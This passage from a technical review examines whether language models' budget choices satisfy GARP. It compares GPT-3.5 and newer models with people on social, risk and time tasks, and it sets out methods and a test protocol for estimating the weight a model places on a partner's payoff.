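| Give everything | 0 | 0 | Linear, b = 0 |
| Put every point where it pays more | 100 | 0 | Linear, b = 0.5 |
| Divide points in proportion to the rates | 80 | 20 | CES, b = 0.5 and r = 1/2 |
| Always split the points evenly | 50 | 50 | CES, b = 0.5 and r close to 0 |
| Equalise the payoffs | 20 | 80 | The smaller of the two payoffs |

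A model that always equalises payoffs and one that always keeps everything can both get perfect consistency scores. A spiteful player, which prefers the partner to have less, also passes. In every budget, reducing the partner's payoff raises the player's own, so a spiteful player keeps everything, just as a selfish one would.

Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse player either keeps everything or equalises the two payoffs, depending on the price of giving. These choices satisfy GARP, so by Afriat's theorem they fit some utility function that rises with the partner's payoff, even though the player's actual utility falls as the partner gets further ahead. Satisfying GARP therefore doesn't show that a player values the partner's payoff.

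### Measuring a violation and the power to detect one

Most people violate GARP at least slightly if they make enough choices, so researchers usually report how severe the violations are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the violations disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, choosing $z_t$ counts as evidence that the player prefers it to $z_s$ only if $c_t(z_s) \le 100e$. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the two-decision example, neither comparison counts once e falls below 0.80, so the index is 0.80, and the player behaves roughly as if it wasted a fifth of its budget.

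The efficiency index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes three alternatives. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices consistent with one another, the money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the contradictions, and the minimum cost index responds to both the number and the severity of contradictions.

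A high score means little if random choices would also score well. In the example, a player violates GARP only by keeping less than a third of the points in the first decision and more than two thirds in the second. Someone who picks both divisions at random does that one time in nine, so 89% of random players would pass. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate such players and report how often they fail. This failure rate is the test's power, and it rises quickly as the experimenter adds budgets that cross one another.

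### People who faced a price of giving

Andreoni and Miller applied this test to altruism in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), and Fisman, Kariv and Markovits continued the approach in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007). Both studies varied the price of giving. Like tripling the gift in the dictator game, this distinguishes a preference for a large total from a preference for equal payoffs.

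About 43% of Andreoni and Miller's givers exactly matched one of three pure types: selfish, equalising or total-maximising. The efficiency index is 1 for all three types, so telling them apart requires looking at the choices themselves.

People generally do well on such tests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, collected earlier human results from many kinds of budget task and found average scores between 0.81 and 0.99. For tasks in which people divide money between themselves and someone else, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, give a range of 0.860 to 0.967.

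### GPT-3.5's budget choices in 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on four kinds of decision. It divided 100 points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 decisions of the same kind with randomly drawn rates, and the researchers did 100 runs of each kind, for 10,000 decisions in total. The prompt told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. The researchers also recruited 347 Americans and gave about a third of them the same tasks, while the others saw one of the two altered presentations described below.

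The budgets gave the test high power, since 99.9% of simulated random players violated GARP. These are the average scores on the efficiency index.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, rates restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
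| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain. The gap looks small on the index but is larger in the pass rates: in the social task, 81% of GPT-3.5's runs had no violation, compared with about 52% of people (inferred from the study's comparison with random choice). Raising the sampling temperature or assigning the model an age, gender, education level or ethnicity did not significantly change the scores.

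The last two columns show less consistent choices. For the first of them, Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the exchange rates from "one point returns 0.8 dollars" to "1.25 points return one dollar". The budgets were the same, so a model maximising any function of the payoffs would have made the same choices. But GPT-3.5's average score in the social task fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Random choices on such budgets scored about 0.72 on average, so the change in notation removed all sign of a consistent preference between its own payoff and the stranger's.

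In the other variation, the model picked from a list of 11 points on the budget line instead of naming its own division. Its scores fell again, though not as far in the social task. People also became less consistent under both changes, but by a much smaller amount. Restating the rates lowered their scores by about 0.03 on average across the four domains, compared with about 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases in its training data, choosing an even split when the rates looked unfamiliar and the first or last option when it saw a list. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split the points evenly, always took the first option or always took the last would satisfy GARP perfectly, as the table of rules shows. If GPT-3.5 was using these shortcuts, it must have switched between them or mixed them with something else.

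### The same weights for money, meat and tomatoes

Because GPT-3.5's standard choices were so consistent, Chen and colleagues estimated its preferences, leaving out any run or person with a consistency score below 0.95. For the social task they used the CES model. The weight on one's own payoff, b, was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for GPT-3.5, and the curvature, r, was 0.33 for people and 0.52 for GPT-3.5. These estimates imply that when kept and given points pay the same, the average person keeps about 82 of the 100 points and GPT-3.5 keeps 52. When a given point pays three times as much as a kept one, people still keep about 73, but GPT-3.5 keeps only 25.

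Chen and colleagues' results at first appear to support the even average strongly. Mei and colleagues had fixed r at 1/2, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated both numbers from choices at many prices and found nearly the same values. Their data also count against the linear model, because a linear player puts all its points on one side at every price except the one where it is indifferent.

The estimates for the other three tasks suggest a different explanation.

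| Decision | GPT-3.5: weight on the first good | GPT-3.5: curvature | People: weight on the first good | People: curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (the larger payout first) | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Time (today first) | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Social (own payoff first) | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Food (meat first) | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

People's estimated parameters vary from task to task, as expected if they feel differently about strangers, delays and tomatoes, but GPT-3.5's hardly vary. A very simple rule, dividing the 100 points in proportion to the two rates in the prompt, would also produce exactly a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 1/2. In one published sample answer, each kept point paid 0.8 dollars and each given point paid 0.2 dollars, and GPT-3.5 kept 80 points and gave 20.

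So GPT-3.5 may have been doing arithmetic on two numbers, largely ignoring what they represented. The estimates don't prove this, since a model could have the same preferences over payoffs to strangers as over groceries. But an "own weight" of 0.51 is a poor measure of generosity if the weight on meat is 0.50.

Another check in the study fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues built artificial players by drawing choices at random from the whole pool of runs. In the social task, 99.8% of the players built from human choices violated GARP, because the choices came from people with different preferences. Only 26% of the players built from GPT-3.5's choices did.

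### Newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and social tasks with four models from 2024 and early 2025. In the standard version, they asked one question at a time and kept the earlier rounds in the conversation. They also tested two variants, one with all 25 questions in a single prompt and one with questions asked one at a time with 21 options each. The table shows the average efficiency index in the social task.

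| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every version, including the one with the list of options that had made GPT-3.5 less consistent. The two small models still became less consistent, and when Llama was given all the questions at once, it scored only slightly above the average for random choices in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues don't report a version with restated exchange rates, the change that had most reduced the consistency of GPT-3.5's social choices. That version would be the most useful one to repeat on current models.

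Both studies also left a model's earlier answers in view, so the model could stay consistent by copying their pattern, even if it had no preference that would carry over to a new conversation. Asking each of the 25 questions in a separate session would prevent this copying.

Evidence is mixed on whether personas make models' choices less consistent. Wang and colleagues assigned models demographic traits and occupations and found no significant effect on consistency. The same personas changed the models' average choices in 36% of comparisons in a set of classic games, so a persona may change what a model chooses without making it less consistent. However, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wen that personas such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

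Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. He recommends treating the tests as diagnostics of one trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function. That seems right, given how much GPT-3.5's score depended on notation.

A newer study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), gives similar evidence from choices about risk, though it doesn't test GARP or involve a partner. Twelve models chose between assets with different returns and risks. They ranked the assets consistently and almost never chose one that was worse on both return and risk. But moving an option within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly a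 model preferred one of the first two to the other. Buchanan and Foster point out that such shifts alter the choice only when a model is close to indifferent. A test that offers only clearly unequal options would therefore not detect them.

### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews proposes using tests like these to evaluate and train models. A developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's answers and use 1 minus the efficiency index as a penalty. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with one another. By Afriat's theorem, choices that satisfy GARP always fit some utility function, so no further test of the same data could rule that out. The paper develops the theory but reports no training experiments.

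The efficiency index has a technical flaw as a penalty because it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. This can happen when one chosen outcome costs exactly the whole budget at the prices where the other was chosen. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous distribution avoids such ties if each answer depends only on its own question. That may not be true in an experiment that keeps earlier questions in the conversation.

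Andrews emphasises a more basic limitation, which is that a coherent model may still have terrible objectives. A model that always keeps everything gets a penalty of zero, and so does one that always gives everything away. A developer who trained only on this penalty might make a model consistently selfish. The penalty is also a weak test with only two goods, because simple rules pass easily. Andrews expects it to be more demanding with more goods. For social preferences, that could mean dividing points among several recipients at different rates.

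His most useful suggestion for measuring b is to describe the same problem in several ways and test all the answers together. Suppose a model keeps everything under one wording and equalises payoffs under another. Its answers would get a perfect score if each wording were tested alone. Mistral Small 3.1 responded to rewording in a similar but less extreme way in Cook and colleagues' dictator game.

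Suppose we combine one answer from each wording. Under the first, kept points pay 50 cents and given points pay a dollar, and the model chooses (50, 0). Under the second, kept points pay a dollar and given points pay 25 cents, and the model chooses (20, 20). The outcome (20, 20) would have required only 60 points in the first problem, and (50, 0) only 50 in the second, so each choice contradicts the other. The efficiency index for the pair is 0.60, and no single b, whatever the curvature, can describe both answers.

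## How to fit and compare the models

Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits any choices that satisfy GARP, but it doesn't identify the function. To test whether the linear model describes a language model's choices, a researcher has to fit it to those choices, allow for noise, and check whether another rule predicts new choices better. The worked examples below use invented data on choices between two fixed allocations.

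### Estimating b and precision together

Suppose a player chooses between options A and B. Let Δx be how much more the player receives under A than under B, and Δy how much more the partner receives. In the linear model, A's advantage in utility is bΔx + (1 − b)Δy. A random-utility model adds a random disturbance to each option's utility before the player picks the higher one. Under the usual assumption about how those disturbances are distributed, the probability of choosing A is

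$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,[\,b\,\Delta x + (1-b)\,\Delta y\,]}}$$

where λ is the precision. If the player chooses A in $Y_j$ of $n_j$ answers to question j, the log-likelihood of all the answers is

$$\ell(b,\lambda) = \sum_j \left[\,Y_j \ln P_j + (n_j - Y_j)\ln(1-P_j)\,\right]$$

The best estimates are the values of b and λ that make this sum largest. A computer normally searches for them, but with only two questions we can solve for them by hand.

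Suppose a model chooses (80, 40) over (50, 50) 80% of the time, and (40, 80) over (60, 40) 60% of the time. Taking the log-odds of each percentage gives

$$\lambda(40b - 10) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386 \qquad\quad \lambda(40 - 60b) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes λ and gives b ≈ 0.60, and substituting that back gives λ ≈ 0.10. Neither question alone would determine both values. The choice of (80, 40), for example, fits a selfish player with λ = 0.046 as well as an even-handed one with λ = 0.14. Fixing λ at 1, as Mei and colleagues did, would give b = 0.28 from one question and 0.66 from the other.

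With 100 independent answers to each question, the standard error is about 0.03 for b and 0.017 for λ. The good fit is not evidence for the linear model, because two parameters can usually reproduce two percentages exactly. We can test the linear model with a third question, a choice between (60, 40) and (50, 50). The estimates predict that the language model will choose (60, 40) about 55% of the time, or between 52% and 58% allowing for their uncertainty.

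If the language model actually chose (60, 40) only 5% of the time, no values of b and λ could account for all three answers. Refitting the linear model to the three questions together gives b ≈ 0.51 and λ ≈ 0.09, which predict rates of 71%, 69% and 50%, while the observed rates are 80%, 60% and 5%. Reporting only the estimate of b would therefore appear to confirm the even average, even though the fitted model gets the third answer badly wrong.

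### Lapses, option order and priors

Some mistakes have nothing to do with how close two options are. A model may misread the question or mix up the labels. The usual way to allow for this is a lapse rate ε, the probability of an answer that ignores the payoffs:

$$P_{\text{lapse}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Questions with a clearly better option help to estimate ε. The options (100, 100) and (20, 20) differ in utility by 80 whatever b is, so at λ = 0.10 the model should almost never choose (20, 20). If it does so in 5% of answers, the lapse rate is about 10%. In the two-question example, allowing for this lapse rate leaves b at 0.60 and raises the precision from 0.10 to 0.11. Ignoring lapses distorts the estimates more when a dataset contains many easy questions, because a few lapses on those questions then lower the estimated precision.

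The choice model needs a separate term for option order. Suppose the language model chooses (80, 40) 90% of the time when the prompt lists it first and 60% of the time when the prompt lists it second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, corresponds to a 79% preference for (80, 40), and half their difference, 0.90, is the advantage of being listed first.

Buchanan and Foster used this correction in their study of investment choices. They swapped the order of the two options and counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position both times. The models never did this when one asset was better on both return and risk. They did it in 14% of pairs when they had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the two assets had equal fitted utility.

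The player's choices are most sensitive to small changes in b when the decision is close, so a good design for estimating b includes many close decisions. However, the order of the options also determines the most answers in these decisions. The experimenter should therefore run every question in both orders, and shouldn't assume that one correction for order fits all questions.

A different problem arises when a model is too consistent. Suppose it always chooses (80, 40) over (50, 50) and (40, 80) over (60, 40). The likelihood then keeps rising as λ grows, and every b between 0.25 and 0.67 fits perfectly. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all values of b equally likely will report an average of about 0.46 if precision is very high. This figure is just the middle of that range, so its closeness to 0.5 isn't evidence for the even average. Narrowing the range requires questions with thresholds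 inside it, rather than more answers to the same questions.

Priors still help by keeping the precision estimate from growing without limit. Abels and colleagues gave every division of weight between the player and its partner the same prior probability, and chose a prior for noise that favours precise choices. They also constrained the sizes of their weights on money, equality and the environment to sum to one. Without that constraint, doubling every weight and halving the precision would not change the predicted choices. The linear model avoids this problem because b and 1 − b already sum to one.

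### Mixtures of types

A 50% choice rate can come from an indifferent player or from two kinds of player who disagree. Suppose half of the wordings lead a language model to act selfishly and the other half lead it to maximise the total payoff. It will never choose (45, 95) over (50, 50) under the first half and always choose it under the second, which averages to 50%. A single linear model fits that average with b = 0.9, but this value doesn't describe the language model's behaviour under any of the wordings.

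A mixture model estimates several types and the share of each:

$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is unit i's choice on question j, $P_k$ is the probability that type k makes that choice, and $\pi_k$ is that type's share. The formula assumes that each unit keeps one type across all its choices. With human subjects, the unit is a person.

For a language model, the natural unit is a wording or a persona. A conversation is harder to use as the unit, because testing whether a type lasts through a conversation requires asking several questions in it, and the model may simply imitate its earlier answers. The argument for using conversations is that they could separate the two clusters of answers a model can give to one prompt, as GPT-4 did when it set its minimum in the ultimatum game at either 1 or 50 dollars.

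### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 subjects

If a researcher sends the same prompt 1,000 times in separate sessions, the answers are independent draws from the model's distribution for that prompt. They measure that distribution precisely, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for an option the model chooses 80% of the time. But a claim about the model's preferences usually concerns what it would do if the question were phrased differently, and these answers contain no information about that.

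Suppose a choice rate averages 80% over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 points between wordings. With W wordings and n answers to each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_w)}{W} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[\,p_w(1-p_w)\,]}{W n}$$

where $p_w$ is the choice rate under wording w. One wording with 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 20 points, and 50 wordings with 20 answers each give a standard error of 3 points. Put another way, the 1,000 answers to one prompt are worth about four independent answers, and the same number spread over 50 wordings are worth about 174.

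The same problem applies to payoffs. An estimate from two payoff questions may depend on peculiarities of those two questions, however often the model answers them. A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty if it resamples in the right units:

1. Draw as many scenarios (sets of payoffs) as the experiment contained, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
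2. Draw the wordings in the same way.
3. For each combination of a drawn scenario and a drawn wording, take all of its answers, in both option orders.
4. Refit the model and record b.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

Resampling individual answers would produce an interval that is much too narrow. With only three or four wordings, even the correct procedure gives a rough interval, so it is better to report each wording's estimate separately.

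Abels and colleagues followed part of this advice. They created 500 scenarios for each game, collecting ten answers for 100 of them and one for each of the rest. The repeated answers help to measure noise, and asking only once about the other scenarios let them include more. Their bootstrap resamples scenarios, but each game had only one description, so their intervals can't include uncertainty about wording, as they acknowledge.

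### Token probabilities as data

Researchers can sometimes skip sampling. If a model must reply with one token, A or B, its score for A minus its score for B is the log-odds of choosing A at temperature 1. This difference gives as much information as an unlimited number of sampled answers to the same prompt.

Buchanan and Foster applied this idea to their investment choices, which measure attitudes to risk and so provide no estimate of b. All twelve models answered without visible reasoning. Each option was a portfolio with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ in percent. The researchers assumed the utility function

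$$V = \mu - \gamma\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where γ is risk aversion (β in their notation). For the seven open-weight models they recorded the token scores for 680 pairs of portfolios in both orders, then regressed the score gap on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ². The coefficient on return is the precision, and the ratio of the two coefficients gives γ. For the five closed models they instead collected 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in each order and maximised the likelihood given above.

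A researcher can estimate b by regressing the score gap on Δx and Δy. The coefficients are λb and λ(1 − b), so they sum to the precision, λ, and dividing the first by this sum gives b.

All twelve models were risk averse, with γ between about 0.003 and 0.011. Their precision varied far more, from 0.04 to 1.48, so it is very risky to compare their preferences while assuming that all the models are equally precise.

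As Buchanan and Foster stress, the rule by which a model turns scores into tokens is mathematically identical to a random-utility model, but this holds for any scores, including ones that don't depend on the payoffs. The better evidence for a utility function is that, after correcting for order, return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps.

Using token probabilities removes sampling noise, but the estimates can still depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion was 0.0091 (standard error 0.0004) under the main prompt, but 0.00015 under a more compact prompt with the same portfolios. The first estimate implies that a portfolio returning 8% would need to return about 3.3 percentage points more to compensate for a rise in its standard deviation from 10% to 20%, while the second implies 0.05 points more. The small standard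 error reflects how well the formula fitted one wording, so it did not show how much the estimate would change with another. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B placed about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two permitted answers, so only the remaining three quarters showed how it chose between A and B. If a model reasons before it answers, the final token's probability depends on that particular chain of reasoning, so a researcher must sample many chains and average over them.

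Reasoning can also change the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their reasoning before choosing, three favoured the first option more strongly and the fourth switched to favouring the second. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell by almost half, while two other models' estimates rose. A weight b estimated from immediate answers may therefore not describe the same model when it reasons before choosing.

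### Recovering a known weight

Before collecting data, a researcher can check whether the planned questions can be used to estimate b accurately. The researcher simulates answers from players with known weights and precisions, fits the model to those answers, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the estimate for a simulated player with b = 0.8 is regularly 0.5, the design can't measure b accurately.

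Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between (80, 40) and (50, 50), then one between (110, 30) and (50, 50). In both, the player gains three dollars for every dollar the partner loses. The linear model's utility gap is 40b − 10 in the first choice and double that in the second. The two answers therefore identify only the product λ(40b − 10), and a simulation would produce estimates of b scattered over most of the range above 0.25. Replacing one of the questions with a choice between (40, 80) and (60, 40) solves the problem.

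The simulated players should include some who don't follow the linear model, such as one who always chooses equal payoffs. If a procedure can't distinguish this player from a linear one, it won't be able to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour in a language model either.

Buchanan and Foster ran a related check on a real model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (adjusted its internal weights) to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then applied their estimator to portfolios that the training had not used. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but given the published standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, both fall outside. The estimates are still close to the targets, and the check shows that the estimator can find a preference in a neural network when the preference has the assumed form.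 An ordinary model's preferences may not have that form.

### Comparison with rival rules

A fitted b is more convincing if the linear model predicts choices better than simpler rules do. The table uses the earlier example, in which the language model chose (60, 40) only 5% of the time. It shows what each rule predicts for a fourth question, using the parameter values that best fit the first three. Suppose the language model chooses (70, 40) over (50, 50) in 30% of its answers to the fourth question.

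| Rule | Free parameters | (80, 40) over (50, 50) | (40, 80) over (60, 40) | (60, 40) over (50, 50) | New: (70, 40) over (50, 50) | Score on new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | | 80% | 60% | 5% | 30% | |
| Linear | 2 | 71% | 69% | 50% | 61% | −0.81 |
| Different weights when ahead and behind | 3 | 80% | 60% | 5% | 31% | −0.61 |
| Always split equally, with lapses | 1 | 42.5% | 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% | −0.64 |
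| Take the larger total, with lapses | 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% | −0.95 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the rule assigned to each actual answer, so values closer to zero are better. On the three fitted questions, the linear model scores almost the same as a rule that picks the larger total payoff, which has one fewer parameter. On the new question, the linear model scores worse than a coin toss.

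Charness and Rabin's function does best. It puts a weight of about 0.70 on the partner's payoff when the player is ahead and 0.16 when the player is behind. The function has three parameters, so its perfect fit to the first three questions is weak evidence. Its prediction for the fourth question is better evidence, but a real comparison would need dozens of new questions.

Held-out prediction works only if the test questions are new. When the same scenario appears in both the training and the test data, a flexible model can do well by reproducing that scenario's choice rate. Abels and colleagues divide their scenarios into four groups and keep every repeat of a scenario in the same group. For their one-shot tasks, they hold out one whole type of task at a time. In a stricter version, they also drop any training question with the same payoffs as a test question.

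A researcher should also hold out some prompt wordings. A model that predicts choices at new payoffs only under the wordings it was fitted to describes how the language model responds to those prompts. If b is meant to describe the language model more generally, the b estimated from some wordings should predict the language model's choices under others.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Scores such as −0.81 are hard to interpret without knowing how well any model could have done. Completeness, a measure that Fudenberg and others proposed in 2019, puts prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

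$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{error of model}}{\text{error of naive rule} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

If the naive rule is a coin toss and the error is the score with its sign reversed, completeness on the three fitted questions is 23% for the linear model and 100% for the function with two partner weights. Researchers have to estimate the lowest possible error when they use human data, but they can calculate it for each prompt from the token probabilities when an open-weight model gives one-token answers.

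High completeness can mean that a model captures something real or merely that it can fit anything. To separate these explanations, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a measure of restrictiveness. The researcher generates random datasets that obey some basic requirement, such as a preference for more money over less, and fits the model to each one. Restrictiveness is the average of

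$$\frac{\text{model's distance from the random data}}{\text{naive rule's distance from the random data}}$$

A model that fits every random dataset scores 0, and one that rarely improves on the naive rule scores close to 1. The ideal model fits real choices well and random choices badly.

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how restrictive it is. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a popular three-parameter formula for choices between gambles predicted people's valuations almost perfectly but also fitted random valuations quite well. Dropping one parameter reduced its accuracy only slightly and made it substantially more restrictive. They also found that two models of how people play unfamiliar games differed in restrictiveness despite having the same number of parameters.

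For social preferences, a sensible basic requirement is that the player doesn't favour an option that is worse for both people. Among choices that meet this requirement, the linear model still rules out a great deal. If the first two choice rates in the example are 80% and 60%, it permits only 55% for the third, whereas the function with two partner weights permits a wide range. The even average is stricter than the linear model because it also fixes b. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes a similar distinction for theories of risk, measuring separately what a formula rules out and what assumptions about its parameters rule out.

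Restrictiveness matters particularly for language models because it is so easy to collect large amounts of data from them. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which guards against fitting noise, tends to favour more flexible models as the dataset grows. A researcher with 100,000 answers may find that a function with ten parameters predicts slightly better than one with two, and still prefer the simpler function. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Liang recommends judging an extra parameter by how much it increases completeness and reduces restrictiveness.

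### A test protocol

The following procedure would test the linear model for about 4,000 answers per language model.

1. Check that the model understands the task. Ross and colleagues required models to calculate both players' earnings before fitting anything, and only six of nine passed for the ultimatum game. Add a few questions in which one option is better for both players, to measure lapses.
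2. Write about 40 payoff questions in which the player can trade its own payoff for the partner's at many different rates. Put the player ahead in some and behind in others, and include an equal split in only some of them.
3. Write at least ten wordings, including some that don't resemble a famous experiment. Ask every question in both orders under every wording, five times each, in separate sessions.
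4. Before collecting answers, simulate linear players and players who follow the rival rules. Change the questions if the fit can't recover b or tell the rules apart.
5. Fit b, precision, lapses and order bias together on three quarters of the scenarios and most of the wordings. Fit the rival rules to the same answers.
6. Score every rule on the remaining scenarios and wordings, and bootstrap the differences between scores by scenario and wording.

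The linear model fails if a rival predicts the held-out choices better and the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero. An interval for b that excludes 0.5 counts against equal weights on the two payoffs, but not against the linear model itself.

One test of the linear model needs no fitting. The model depends only on the differences between the two options, so adding the same amount to the partner's payoff in both should not change the player's choice. Choosing (60, 40) over (50, 50) gives the player 10 more and the partner 10 less, and so does choosing (60, 90) over (50, 100). A linear player must therefore favour the corresponding option in both questions, whatever its b. Noise that grows with the size of the payoffs could move its choice rate closer to 50% but not past it.

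The player with two partner weights in the table would choose (60, 40) 5% of the time and (60, 90) 99% of the time. In a similar test on people, most of Charness and Rabin's subjects accepted a trade that made the payoffs equal but refused the same trade when it put the partner ahead, which the linear model can't explain. If a language model's majority choice reverses between such matched questions, in both option orders and under most wordings, the linear model is wrong for that language model at every value of b.

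## Inferring preferences from repeated dilemmas

If b, the weight on a player's own payoff, is a stable property of a language model, the value estimated in one setting should predict the model's choices in another. Abels and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models. In one-shot allocation tasks, the models put roughly equal weight on their own payoff and the partner's, similar to what Mei and colleagues had estimated for ChatGPT. But in repeated games, the same models put almost no weight on the partner's payoff.

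The method is a form of inverse game theory. It infers what players value from how they play, whereas ordinary game theory takes their values as given and predicts how they will play.

### A utility function and a model of mistakes

Written with b (the paper reports 1 − b, which it calls altruism), the utility function is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{10}\left\{\, m\,[\,b\,x + (1-b)\,y\,] - g\,|x-y| + e\,E \,\right\}, \qquad m + |g| + e = 1$$

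Here x and y are the two players' total earnings by the end of the game, and E is an environmental outcome that adds nothing to anyone's earnings. The weight m applies to money, g to the gap between the players' earnings, and e to the environment. A player with a negative g likes gaps. The 10 is the number of tokens each player receives per round.

When e is zero, this is Charness and Rabin's two-player function in different notation. The weight on the player's own payoff is b + g/m when the player is behind and b − g/m when it is ahead, so b is the average of the two. Because a separate term captures dislike of payoff gaps, that dislike doesn't distort b the way it would in the linear model.

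Five more parameters describe how the player turns these values into choices:

- a discount factor δ, which reduces the value of whatever happens in later rounds
- a probability ω that the player considers only the current round
- the precision λ
- a repetition bias κ, which makes the player more or less likely to repeat its previous action
- a lapse rate ε

With eleven possible actions, the probability of action a is

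$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right] + \frac{\varepsilon}{11}$$

where $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from the discounted utility of all remaining rounds and $p_{\text{one}}$ from the current round alone. Each is a logit formula with precision λ, plus κ for the previous action.

The model should include planning, as a two-round public goods game shows. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's last contribution. The player loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, but a token contributed in round one also leads the partner to contribute one in round two, which returns 0.9 tokens to the player.

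| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | Contributes everything | Contributes nothing |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | Contributes nothing | Contributes nothing |
| b = 0.5, plans ahead | Contributes everything | Contributes everything |

In round one, a selfish player who plans ahead is indistinguishable from an altruist. A short-sighted player refuses to contribute, even though a contribution in round one eventually earns each player half a token. If the analysis assumes perfect planning, no b from 0 to 1 can explain that refusal. Estimating b and the player's foresight together avoids attributing such mistakes to b, though the data may still not separate the two.

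### Three games and fifteen allocation tasks

The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. They played three games of one to five rounds, choosing a whole number from 0 to 10 in each round.

| Game | What the choice does | Selfish play in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor and the rest of its value to the partner | Contribute nothing |
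| Collective risk | If joint contributions miss a threshold, both players risk losing part of what they kept | Contribute only if that costs less than the expected loss |
| Common pool | Effort extracts tokens from a shared resource, and each unit earns less as total effort rises | Stop when crowding makes more effort unprofitable |

The 500 scenarios for each game varied the returns, the number of rounds, the players' initial earnings and the environmental stakes. Each model played up to 1,400 games per persona and type of dilemma, and the whole study included about 315,000 games.

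This variety lets the public goods game distinguish many values of b. In the last round, a player who ignores the gap and the environment contributes only if b is below a threshold. Calculated from the published payoff rule, that threshold ranges from 0.36 to 0.99 across the scenarios.

The partner was a script. Depending on the scenario, it contributed a fixed amount, copied the model's previous choice, punished low contributions for one round, or followed a rule specific to the game, such as making up any shortfall between the model's contribution and the threshold. The prompt stated the rule, so the model didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

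Abels and colleagues then gave the models 15 elicitation tasks containing 220 questions. In six tasks, the model divided money between itself and a passive recipient. The other nine involved environmental causes, through payments to a non-profit organisation or the retirement of emission permits. The researchers designed five tasks and adapted ten from earlier studies of people. They fitted the same utility function to the answers. Because one-shot questions require no planning, they used only precision and lapses to account for mistakes.

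### Even weights in one setting, selfish weights in the other

With no persona, all three models had an estimated b of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks and close to 1 in every game. The models also put much more weight on the environment in the elicitation tasks than in the games. Their weight on the payoff gap was close to zero in both.

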